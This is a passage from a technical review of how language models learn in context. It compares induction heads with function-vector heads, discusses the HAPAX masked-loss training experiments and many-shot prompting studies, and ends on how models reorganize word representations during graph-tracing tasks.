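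Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama 2 model, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random text, and an FV score, computed much as Todd and colleagues did. They classed the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and FV heads, respectively. They computed the FV scores on 26 tasks and tested the ablated models on 19 others, with ten demonstrations per prompt and 100 prompts per task.

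In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was only 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, a typical FV head has a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore also remove many of the FV heads, and researchers may attribute their effects to induction.

To prevent this, Yin and Steinhardt used what they call ablation with exclusion. To remove $n$ induction heads, they took the $n$ with the highest induction scores, skipping any in the top 2% by FV score. To remove $n$ FV heads, they swapped the two scores. They varied $n$ from 1% to 20% of the model's heads.

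Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and the drop approached that from removing FV heads as $n$ grew. With exclusion, most of this effect disappeared. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still lowered it much more. The result was the same whether the removed heads' outputs were replaced with averages, zeros or the outputs of other heads.

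The difference between the effects of induction heads and FV heads on few-shot accuracy grows with model size. The effects are similar in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Induction scores, however, are about the same in small and large models, and FV scores show no clear relationship with size.

The comparison favours FV heads in one respect. The FV score measures how well a head restores correct answers to few-shot prompts, which is close to what the ablation measures, though on different tasks. The induction score measures only attention to random tokens. This difference might help explain why FV heads matter more, but not why removing induction heads is no worse than removing random ones.

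When the experimenters remove induction heads, exclusion also leaves in place every head that scores highly on both measures. Such a head might find the answers in the demonstrations by literal induction and then carry task information from them, in which case both functions would matter. Heads with both functions can't be the full explanation, though, because removing FV heads with lower induction scores still reduces performance a lot.

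Overlap may not fully explain Crosbie and Shutova's result either. They removed at most 3% of heads, and few of these would have been FV heads if Llama-3-8B resembles the 12 models. The task may also explain the result, because a model must get arbitrary labels like "Foo" from the prompt. Gao and Gao's results complicate this explanation, since Llama-3.2-3B favoured the right arbitrary label *more* strongly without its top induction heads. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments with FV heads excluded would help settle this.

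### Why token-loss difference gives the opposite answer

Yin and Steinhardt also measured token-loss difference, which is how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, on 10,000 texts. Unlike in the few-shot test, removing induction heads did more damage than removing FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind did little more damage than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues had used token-loss difference, so the few-shot result does not contradict theirs.

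Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three newly trained models. The first is an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 during training by repeatedly duplicating some of them. The third has 28 layers but runs eight of them twice. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the opposite was true for token-loss difference.

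They also measured the damage at every position in a text. With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing FV heads was substantial near the beginning and then mostly levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. This explains the reversal. An ablation that adds 0.3 nats to the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token makes the model much worse but leaves the token-loss difference unchanged. An ablation that adds 0.1 nats at the 50th token and 0.2 at the 500th does less harm overall but lowers the difference by 0.1.

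FV heads can therefore be important for predicting ordinary text even if removing them has little effect on token-loss difference. In the ordinary 36-layer model, removing them raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the 4,096-token context. In the other two models, induction heads eventually became more important.

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it acquires its depth. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger numbers of induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Duplicating the layers had copied the induction circuit, which may be why the finished model uses it more. Even in the grown and looped models, FV heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot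 performance.

### Do FV heads begin as induction heads?

Even if induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy in a large model, they might have been necessary earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots from the training of each Pythia model. Strong induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. FV heads appeared around step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, then improved gradually.

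Many FV heads were induction heads early in training, with induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed from an FV head to an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be an early version of the FV mechanism that lets the model use its context in a simple way until it learns a better one. Or FV heads may combine induction with something else, which would lower their induction scores because their attention now serves several purposes. They favour the first explanation because removing FV heads with low induction scores does so much damage. However, it doesn't account for FV heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

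A head can also keep contributing to induction after its induction score falls. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, screened every head for induction at ten points in the training of three models with about a billion active parameters each. The induction heads that formed early overlapped little with the final set (a Jaccard index of about 0.3). Some of the early heads turned into attention sinks, and ablation showed that the model no longer needed them. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token instead of the token after each copy. A list of heads with high induction scores would omit these heads, but the model still needed them, presumably because finding an earlier copy is a step in one version of the induction circuit.

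These histories show what usually happens in training, but not whether it has to happen. A head might pass through an induction stage simply because copying is easy to learn and reduces the loss early on. Researchers have to change the training to find out whether the stage is necessary.

### Adding practice at copying

One such change is to encourage induction, to see whether few-shot learning improves. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short copying exercises. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, an exercise came before about half of the ordinary passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions used reversed copies or a mixture of forward and reversed copies.

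At the two smaller sizes, the exercises produced induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more of them, but few-shot accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model did better on simple tasks from Todd and colleagues. But the exercises didn't strengthen induction at that size. Of the heads that Sabry and Belz selected, twelve had positive copying scores in the ordinary model, compared with six in the model trained on forward copying. The result therefore doesn't show that stronger induction fails to help at 1 billion parameters. The exercises also displaced some natural text, and every model trained on them was worse at predicting ordinary text.

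In this study, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the simple tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary training makes these heads causally necessary. But they did not exclude FV heads from the ablation, so the overlap between the two types may again account for some of the drop.

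### Training without a reward for copying

The opposite change is to discourage induction and see whether few-shot learning still develops. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025, revised 2026), using a training method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

Language models normally learn from their loss on every token. HAPAX leaves out any token that an induction head could have predicted by matching the token before it. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the set of omitted positions is

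$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

For example, when "The Dursleys" occurs a second time, the method leaves "D", "urs" and "leys" out of the loss, because each follows the same token as before. The model still reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them there. In the main experiment, this excluded 13.2 billion of 41.7 billion training tokens (31.7%) from the loss. Şahin and colleagues trained one 1-billion-parameter model this way and another on the normal loss, with the same architecture, data and random seed.

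The method greatly reduced copying. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating 25 random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether training on fewer tokens caused the drop, the researchers trained a third model with the same number of positions omitted at random. After 5,000 steps, that model scored 93.5%, the ordinary model 93.7%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%.

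The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues described was also absent in the HAPAX model. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached prefix-matching scores above 0.8, most of them suddenly, while in the HAPAX model only one did, and it developed gradually. Token-loss difference jumped in the ordinary model but got worse in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no jump either, and the two models did not differ statistically significantly. Two more pairs of training runs with different seeds showed the same general pattern.

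### Did the model still learn from demonstrations?

Şahin and colleagues distinguish extractive tasks, whose answer is in the prompt, from abstractive tasks, whose answer the model must produce from what it learned in training. As expected, the HAPAX model was generally worse at extractive tasks. Abstractive tasks are the more interesting test, and the researchers used 34 of them, including capitals, plurals and translation, with five demonstrations each.

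Some supposedly abstractive tasks have only a few possible answers. If the task is to name a musician's instrument and there are only four possible instruments, the right one will often appear in the demonstrations, and a model can score well by copying it. The researchers therefore added a target-excluded test, in which none of the demonstrations has the same answer as the query. They also trained a stricter variant that omits a token if it and the token before it are merely similar to an earlier pair, such as when "National" appears with and without a leading space. This removed 52.5% of the training tokens and reduced random repetition by 89%.

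| Average accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard demonstrations | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| Target excluded | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |

The HAPAX model thus kept its ability to do abstractive tasks, on average, despite losing much of its ability to copy. It also learned to do these tasks at about the same point in training as the ordinarily trained model. In the two extra pairs of runs, both models scored below 3% on the target-excluded test until step 3,000, then improved together. Results were similar for a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters each, where HAPAX scored 25.2% on the standard test and the ordinarily trained model scored 23.0%.

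The target-excluded scores probably exaggerate HAPAX's advantage. On sentiment, the ordinary model fell from 64.6% to 2.7% when the right answer was missing from the demonstrations. Because there are only two possible labels, all five demonstrations then have the wrong one, and a model that follows them will nearly always be wrong. *In-Context Fixation* reported a similar failure in other models. The HAPAX model rose from 17.4% to 36.8%, which suggests that it tends to avoid answers it has just seen.

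Its training would encourage that. Suppose "A" was followed by "B" earlier in a text and "A" has just appeared again. HAPAX counts the next token toward the loss only if it is not "B", so the model can reduce its loss by ruling "B" out. Ruling out such tokens helps on the target-excluded test, where the answers in the demonstrations are always wrong.

Tasks in which answers rarely repeat give a fairer comparison, because excluding the target changes little. The HAPAX model did better on the past tense of verbs (78.2% vs. 55.3%), plurals (76.6% vs. 63.9%) and capitals (42.3% vs. 29.6%), but worse at capitalizing whole words (59.0% vs. 78.2%). Avoiding earlier answers may have helped it a little even on these tasks. Both models scored very low on many other tasks, including translation (6.1% and 4.3% on average) and antonyms (near zero), so these tasks provide little evidence.

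The stricter variant is harder to interpret. On the target-excluded test, it did significantly better than the ordinary model on 16 tasks and significantly worse on 10, but its average was lower. The researchers did not compare it with a model that lost 52.5% of its tokens at random, so its weaker performance could come from the loss of copying or from learning from less than half of the text. Although it had very little ability to copy, it still named the right capital 29.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as the ordinary model.

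### What survived the masking

These results are strong evidence that abstractive in-context learning doesn't require the abrupt formation of many induction heads or a strong ability to copy, but weaker evidence that it can develop with no induction at all. The HAPAX model's one strong prefix-matching head developed over about 1,800 steps, possibly before abstractive accuracy began to rise. The model's repetition of random tokens also seems to have recovered somewhat after step 5,000, from 13.3% to perhaps 30%.

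Şahin and colleagues suggest that some prefix matching survives because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as combining the pieces of a word, and later heads can then use the information these heads provide. To test this, they inserted the output of a layer with a previous-token head from the partly trained ordinary model into the same model before training. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect was small, but the heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training.

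HAPAX may also favor keeping the matching half of the circuit. To rule out "B", a head must first find the earlier "A" and attend to what followed it. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that abstractive learning is separate from copying than that it is separate from matching.

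This weakens Yin and Steinhardt's first explanation. FV heads and concept heads still developed under HAPAX, and ablation showed that FV heads remained important for abstractive tasks, so FV heads don't need to develop from strong copying heads, though they might still develop from heads that learned to match. Tracing the HAPAX model's FV heads back through training would show whether their prefix-matching scores were ever high. Longer training would help too, since these runs stopped at step 19,900, not long after FV heads appeared in the Pythia models.

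A cleaner test would also prevent matching, but models can compensate for attempts to do so. Şahin and colleagues added a penalty for the prefix-matching pattern to the loss. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still repeat random tokens because its heads learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. In a 160-million-parameter model, they also reset the weights of any head whose score rose above 0.3, but the model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. *Patterning* (2026) almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming by suppressing the relevant tokens during training, but according to Şahin and colleagues, its model had only 3 million parameters, probably too few to learn most of these tasks under any training method.

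## What changes with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations

Nearly all the circuits described so far were found using prompts with at most a few dozen demonstrations. A modern context window has room for thousands, and models often keep improving well past the first hundred. The three main explanations for this continued improvement lead to different predictions.

One explanation for why more demonstrations help is that the model already learned the task in training, and the demonstrations help it identify which task it faces. Suppose the odds that a prompt shows a particular task start at 1 to 99, and each example is twice as likely under that task as under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, each example doubles the odds, so they pass even at the seventh example and exceed 10,000 to 1 after twenty. Most of the benefit should therefore come early, unless the possible tasks are hard to tell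 apart. If each example were only 1% more likely under the right task, it would take 462 examples to reach even odds.

The model may instead copy labels from the demonstrations that most resemble the new input, as reader heads do. Suppose there are 77 equally common labels. A prompt with 10 random examples contains the right label about 12% of the time, and one with 100 examples about 73% of the time. With 1,500 examples there are about 19 for each label, so some of them probably resemble the new input closely. If the model copies labels this way, accuracy should keep rising as long as extra examples bring closer matches, and removing the closest matches should lower it the most.

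Finally, the model may learn a new mapping from what many demonstrations have in common. If so, it should do well even on inputs that resemble none of them, and its answers should depend on the whole set.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* uses two terms from Pan and colleagues (2023). Task recognition means working out which labels are possible. Task learning means working out which inputs go with which labels, whether by copying from similar examples or by fitting a new rule. In prompts with eight demonstrations, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% of heads for task recognition, but only about halfway down for task learning, as random heads would. Induction heads thus seem to help mainly by promoting all the labels used in the prompt, and less by favouring the right one.

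### From ten examples to a thousand

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested models with about 7 billion parameters on five datasets of short texts, with 6 to 151 labels each. For a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context window, going from 10 to 1,000 random demonstrations raised accuracy by 36.8 percentage points on average, and by as much as 50.8. The researchers allowed only valid labels as answers, so these gains can't come just from learning which labels exist.

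They also compared random demonstrations with ones that BM25, a standard search formula, picked for sharing words with the query. On Banking-77, a set of customer messages to a bank with 77 labels, BM25 raised accuracy over random selection by 51.5 points with one demonstration, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. We would expect this if the model copies from similar examples, because a single close match is very useful and a large random sample will contain close matches anyway. If demonstrations only identified the task, a message about a lost card should help about equally whether or not the query also concerned a lost card.

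*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) finds the same pattern more widely, across 18 datasets and four types of task. When the prompt was long, selecting examples carefully gave no significant gain over selecting them at random.

The order of the demonstrations also mattered less in long prompts. Shuffling 1,000 of them changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling 10. But grouping them by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in a test with 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150, which has 151 labels. Bertsch and colleagues infer that the model encodes an example better when nearby examples have different labels. Another possibility is that the model tends to repeat the last label, because at least 87% of labels in the sorted prompt are the same as the one before. Shuffling only the last few dozen examples would help distinguish the two explanations,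 because it would break the pattern near the query and leave most of the prompt sorted.

### Do the examples need to see one another?

If the model only looks up similar examples, blocking attention between them should have little effect on performance. But blocking attention between distant examples should lower performance if the model gradually refines a rule with each new example.

Bertsch and colleagues divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each example attend only to earlier examples in its own block, the two blocks before it, and the first block of the prompt, which served as an attention sink. The query could still attend to everything. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples recovered 95% of the accuracy of full attention, while blocks of fewer than ten reduced accuracy almost to zero. With blocks of about ten examples, adding more blocks raised accuracy a lot, although no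 example could attend to more than 39 others.

Bertsch and colleagues conclude that long prompts help mainly because the query has more examples to retrieve from. The experiment is good evidence that the model doesn't need to build a rule across the whole set while processing the examples. But the query still attends to all of them, so the model could combine them into a new mapping at that point. If each demonstration adds its own task signal to a sum, as Dong and colleagues conjecture, the examples can jointly determine a mapping without interacting with each other.

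It is also unclear why the examples need any neighbours at all. In a follow-up from the same group, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, tested several attention patterns with blocks of 50, again on a version of Llama 2 and averaging over the same five datasets:

| What a block can attend to | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
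| Everything before it | 84% |
| Itself, the two previous blocks and the first block | 82% |
| Itself and the first block | 27% |
| Only itself | 9% |

In the third row, each example can attend to up to 99 others, far more than the 39 that were enough in the earlier experiment, so the number of accessible examples can't explain the collapse. Even on the dataset with only six labels, accuracy fell from 93% to 24%. The model may have trouble with the sudden break at the start of each block, in which case the neighbouring blocks would help by keeping the text continuous rather than by providing information about the task.

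Xiao and colleagues also let the query attend to only the first block and the 30% of blocks that shared the most words with the query. With a pool of about 3,000 demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 90%, compared with 91% with attention to all of them. This fits the copying explanation, but 30% of 3,000 is about 900 demonstrations, which might be enough regardless of how they are chosen.

### Tasks with no label to copy

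Evidence from classification can't show how demonstrations help with translation or maths, because a long classification prompt usually contains the right answer, while the translation of a new sentence or the solution to a new maths problem usually isn't in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues urge caution in extending their results to other tasks. In the one other task they tested, summarizing conversations, scores rose up to at least 250 demonstrations, but choosing similar demonstrations sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

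Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, measured how much different tasks depend on similar examples. At seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, they removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the query or the 10% least similar. If $S$ is the model's score, their measure is

$$\text{sample learning ratio} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l} \frac{S_l(\text{least similar removed})}{S_l(\text{most similar removed})}$$

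A ratio above 1 means that similar examples matter more. All the classification tasks tested had high ratios, while mathematics, summarization and most reasoning tasks were close to 1. The pattern remained when dissimilar examples with the same labels replaced the most similar ones. So in classification, a model benefits from examples that resemble the query, not just from seeing the right label more often.

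A ratio near 1 could mean that the model must learn from all the examples, as Zou and colleagues interpret it, or that the examples make no difference. The second explanation may apply to some of their tasks. They classify the harder questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, as requiring learning from all the examples, yet they found that ARC scores improved little as demonstrations were added. A ratio near 1 is evidence of learning only if the score also rises with more examples.

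In tests of 11 open models, classification improved steadily with longer prompts, and summarization improved more and more slowly. Translation and science questions showed no clear trend. Mathematics improved only when the demonstrations included worked solutions and the model was strong.

Translation into languages with little training data should give models something new to learn from demonstrations. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) gave models up to a million tokens of demonstrations. Most of the improvement came within the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, and quality declined as prompts approached the models' maximum length. The paper suggests that attention becomes too dispersed, the same dilution problem that affects retrieval heads.

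### The shape of the curve

A plot of performance against the number of demonstrations might reveal which explanation is right. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived the curve that task identification should produce. In its simplest form, the probability that the model gives to the correct next example after $n$ demonstrations is

$$p(n) = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,Kn} + \rho_- P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

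Here $\rho_+$ is the prior probability of the right task and $\rho_-$ that of the alternatives. $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the probabilities that the right task and the alternatives, respectively, assign to a correct example, and $K$ is how much each demonstration counts as evidence. The formula is an average of $P_+$ and $P_-$, weighted by how likely each task is after $n$ demonstrations.

The earlier illustration corresponds to $\rho_+ = 0.01$, $\rho_- = 0.99$ and $K = 1$, with $P_+$ twice $P_-$. If $P_+ = 0.8$ and $P_- = 0.4$, the probability starts at 0.40, reaches 0.63 after seven examples and is almost 0.80 after fourteen. By then, each new example halves the remaining gap to 0.80.

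The usual alternative is a power law, which normally describes the loss:

$$L(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

This curve flattens much more slowly. With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the remaining gap always takes four times as many demonstrations.

Arora and colleagues compared the two on small transformers that they had trained on synthetic text from five known sources. They measured each formula's typical error as a fraction of the average probability:

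| | Bayesian law | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the whole curve | 0.0279 | 0.0274 |
| Fitted to the first 5%, tested on the rest | 0.0493 | 0.0621 |

Both formulas fit a known curve about equally well, but the Bayesian law's error is about 21% lower when it has to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. Its fitted priors were roughly equal across the five sources, which matches how the researchers made the data. However, the only thing to learn from these prompts was which of the five sources produced them, so the test favoured a formula based on identifying tasks. Similar curves appear when the demonstrations show behaviour that developers have trained a model to avoid.

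A power law wouldn't rule out task identification either. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that any model that accurately predicts text from a mixture of sources must become less uncertain as it reads, whatever its architecture, because the context narrows down the source. In one of their examples, part of the training text is about Harry Potter and part is about Willy Wonka, and induction heads help the model work out which it is reading. They trained transformers on several simple processes for which they could calculate the best possible loss at each position, and the models' losses converged to those values. They also show that a suitable mixture of sources can produce a power law, so the shape of the curve can't settle which explanation is right.

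### Demonstrations with worked solutions

More recent studies use tasks where copying an answer shouldn't be enough. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations, each with a question, a worked solution and an answer. The questions were about geometry, number theory and detective stories. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally improved with more demonstrations. Results for other models were erratic, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 could get worse.

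On Banking-77, the demonstrations most similar to the query still worked better than the least similar ones, but on the reasoning tasks they worked worse than either the least similar or an unselected set. Chung and colleagues point out that two problems can have similar wording but require different methods, so a close match may suggest the wrong one. The reasoning results are strong evidence that the model is not simply copying from the demonstrations on these tasks.

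To test whether models learn methods from the solutions, they kept each question and answer but replaced every solution with the one from the first demonstration. These are the accuracies on geometry:

| | 16, own solutions | 16, same solution | 128, own solutions | 128, same solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.2% | 67.0% | 73.1% | 70.6% |

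With 128 demonstrations, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B both did better when the solutions matched the questions, so they seem to use some of the content. But with mismatched solutions, Qwen3-8B still kept 87% of its gain from increasing the demonstrations from 16 to 128, and Qwen3-14B kept about half. Models also improved more with solutions they had written themselves than with the dataset's solutions, even when some of their own reached wrong answers. Much of the benefit may come from showing the model what kind of work to do, which is closer to identifying a known task than to learning a new method.

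Order also had a different effect than it did in classification. Chung and colleagues tried five random orders of the same demonstrations and found that accuracy varied more as the number of demonstrations grew. They propose that models, like students, learn best from a smooth sequence. To measure smoothness, they represented each demonstration as a point in space and added up how sharply the path through the points turned at each one. Orders with more total turning tended to have lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.55).

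Putting demonstrations in a smoother order helps, but it doesn't consistently help more in longer prompts. Choosing a smoother order raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on geometry from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64 demonstrations, but only from 75.8% to 76.0% with 128. In a controlled comparison, GPT-5.2 saw the same examples ordered either smoothly or with sharp turns. The smooth order's advantage on geometry was 7.7 points with 16 demonstrations and 0.6 points with 128, while on number theory it was between 1.9 and 3.2 points for every number of demonstrations tested.

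Order effects are evidence against the model being an ideal Bayesian, because multiplying the same odds in a different order gives the same result. They are weaker evidence that the model learns step by step, because a model that weighted some positions more than others, as reader heads do with recent labels, would also be sensitive to order.

### Learning numerical functions

An unfamiliar numerical function is a purer test of learning because the right output may never have appeared in the prompt. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew random functions of one to four variables and gave Qwen3 models up to 49 noisy examples of each. They compared the models with a method that copies the output of the nearest example and with Gaussian-process regression, which is given the family of functions the examples come from and makes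 close to the best possible prediction.

The models' errors were well below those of nearest-neighbour copying and approached the regression's as examples accumulated. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models fit functions and don't just recall earlier values.

Nearest-neighbour copying is a weak baseline here, however. According to the paper's description, the functions and the noise each have a variance of 0.001. The error from copying a neighbour's output includes the noise in both that output and the target, so its variance is at least 0.002. Always predicting zero, the average value of these functions, would do at least as well.

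Coming close to the regression is more impressive but may not require a mechanism very different from copying. The regression's prediction is a weighted sum of the observed outputs, with weights that depend on how the inputs are related. An attention head that averaged the values of several similar examples would do something comparable, and the averaging would also remove much of the noise. To distinguish learning from this softer form of copying, researchers would need to compare the models with a weighted average of the nearest examples.

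### A description counted in demonstrations

Prompts often both describe and demonstrate a task. If the model combines the description and the demonstrations according to Bayes' rule, the description should have less influence as demonstrations accumulate. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) tested this by measuring how many demonstrations a description can replace.

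In their main test of language models, the model sees a few noisy numbers and has to predict the next one. The description says that the numbers' true mean is probably close to some value $m$. If the description is as precise as $c$ demonstrations, and the $n$ numbers shown have an average of $\bar y$, the ideal prediction is

$$\frac{c\,m + n\,\bar y}{c+n}$$

With $c = 36$, the description should have 90% of the weight when there are 4 demonstrations, 50% when there are 36, and 3.5% when there are 1,000. It is still worth about 36 demonstrations in the longest prompt, but adding 36 demonstrations to 1,000 makes little difference.

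A task description that might be wrong can become more valuable as demonstrations accumulate, because they can be used to check it. Nguyen and colleagues calculated this for a regression problem with five unknowns and a very precise description that had a 10% chance of being about the wrong task. The description was worth 4.7 demonstrations to an ideal predictor that had seen none, and 83.5 to one that had seen a hundred.

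They then tested six language models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, on prompts with a description and one, two or four demonstrations. In this range, the precise description is worth about 35 demonstrations to the ideal predictor. All five models tested without reasoning got less than a third of that value from the description, because they gave the demonstrations too much weight. With reasoning, four of the six models predicted almost as well as the ideal. When the prompt stated a 10% risk that the description was wrong, the description's ideal value fell to 5.0 demonstrations. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched this value with reasoning, but without reasoning they got a value of only about 1 demonstration.

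Current models can weigh prior information against evidence correctly when they can write out the steps, but they do it poorly when they must answer directly. When they write out the steps, they may just be doing the arithmetic, which reveals little about how attention heads use demonstrations. Their poor direct answers suggest that the Bayesian account is at best a rough description of what happens without written reasoning. The prompts tested were short, though, and nobody seems to have measured how the balance between prior and evidence changes over hundreds of demonstrations.

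### Leading models and individual heads

The largest gains from many demonstrations have been in fairly small models. Bertsch and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, among the strongest models in 2024, between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy rose at first but soon levelled off. They did not restrict answers to valid labels in this test, and the number of invalid answers kept falling after accuracy had stopped rising. At least some of the benefit therefore came from task recognition.

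GPT-5.2 appears to be the newest leading model with published results for more than a hundred demonstrations. In tests by Chung and colleagues, going from 16 to 128 demonstrations in their original order raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 85.7% on the detective stories and from 89.6% to 91.5% on number theory. Its accuracy on geometry barely changed, going from 76.0% to 75.8%. Nguyen and colleagues tested newer models, but with at most 64 demonstrations.

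No published study seems to have examined individual attention heads with more than a hundred demonstrations either. Gao and Gao traced their circuit with up to twelve, and their formula for the readers' attention failed on longer prompts, where each head seemed to divide a fixed amount of attention among the matching labels. Whether the same readers find the right 19 examples among 1,500 is unknown. Researchers could test this directly by recording where the readers attend in a prompt that long, then ablating them to see whether the advantage of having close matches disappears.

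The closest evidence concerns whole layers and few-shot prompts. In *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) ran models on the same queries with and without a fixed set of demonstrations. For each layer, they fitted a linear map plus a constant that uses what the heads compute without demonstrations to predict how the demonstrations change the attention output. They then built these maps into the weights and left the demonstrations out of the prompt. On 12 classification tasks, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 80.7% with this method, compared with 78.6% with the demonstrations in the prompt and 73.5% with function vectors.

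The demonstrations' effect on a query therefore seems to vary with the query in a fairly simple way. The model may have extracted a general mapping from the examples, but the result is also compatible with copying, because each layer's map has millions of parameters, which may be enough to store the outcome of a lookup for every common kind of query.

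## Representations that reorganize as the context grows

A long prompt can also change how a model represents the words in it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations") with a task called graph tracing. They placed 16 familiar, unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid that the model never saw. The prompt was a random walk over the grid, so each word was directly above, below or beside the one before it, as in "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model had to continue with a neighbour of the current word. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours.

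To see how Llama-3.1-8B represents the words, they average each word's residual stream over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They then plot the words along the two directions in which the 16 averages differ most, which they find with principal component analysis (PCA). As the walk gets longer, the plot comes to resemble the hidden grid. They also place words on a ring and show the model random pairs of neighbours. For one ring, the model's representations of "apple" and "orange" are close together in layer 6, as expected of two fruits, but by layer 26 they are almost opposite each other, as the words are on the ring.

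A new context doesn't always replace the words' original meanings in the model's representations. When the words are days of the week in a scrambled order, the first two main directions still show the ordinary weekly cycle, and the ring for the new order appears in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model nevertheless follows the scrambled order.

### Dirichlet energy

Park and colleagues measure how close neighbours are with the Dirichlet energy:

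$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise.

Suppose four words form a ring in the order apple, sand, math, milk. At first, their vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so the squared distance between any two is 2. The ring has four pairs of neighbours and the sum counts each pair twice, so the energy is 8 × 2 = 16. Suppose that after a long prompt, the vectors are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, in ring order. The squared distance between neighbours is now 1, so the energy falls to 8.

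The energy would also fall if all the vectors shrank, and it would be zero if they were identical. Dividing it by the same sum over all pairs of words, neighbours or not, corrects for shrinking. In the example, this normalized energy falls from 16/24 (0.67) to 8/16 (0.50), so neighbours have moved closer relative to other pairs.

In Llama, the energy reaches its minimum shortly before accuracy starts to rise rapidly. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. They hypothesize that the model in effect runs an optimization that lowers the energy. They also prove that if vectors minimize the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components give a standard two-dimensional drawing of the graph.

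### The argument against memorization

The model might simply remember which words have followed which. To test this, Park and colleagues consider a model that always answers correctly if the current word has appeared before, and otherwise fails. If each of the $l$ words in the prompt is a random draw from $n$ words, its expected accuracy is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

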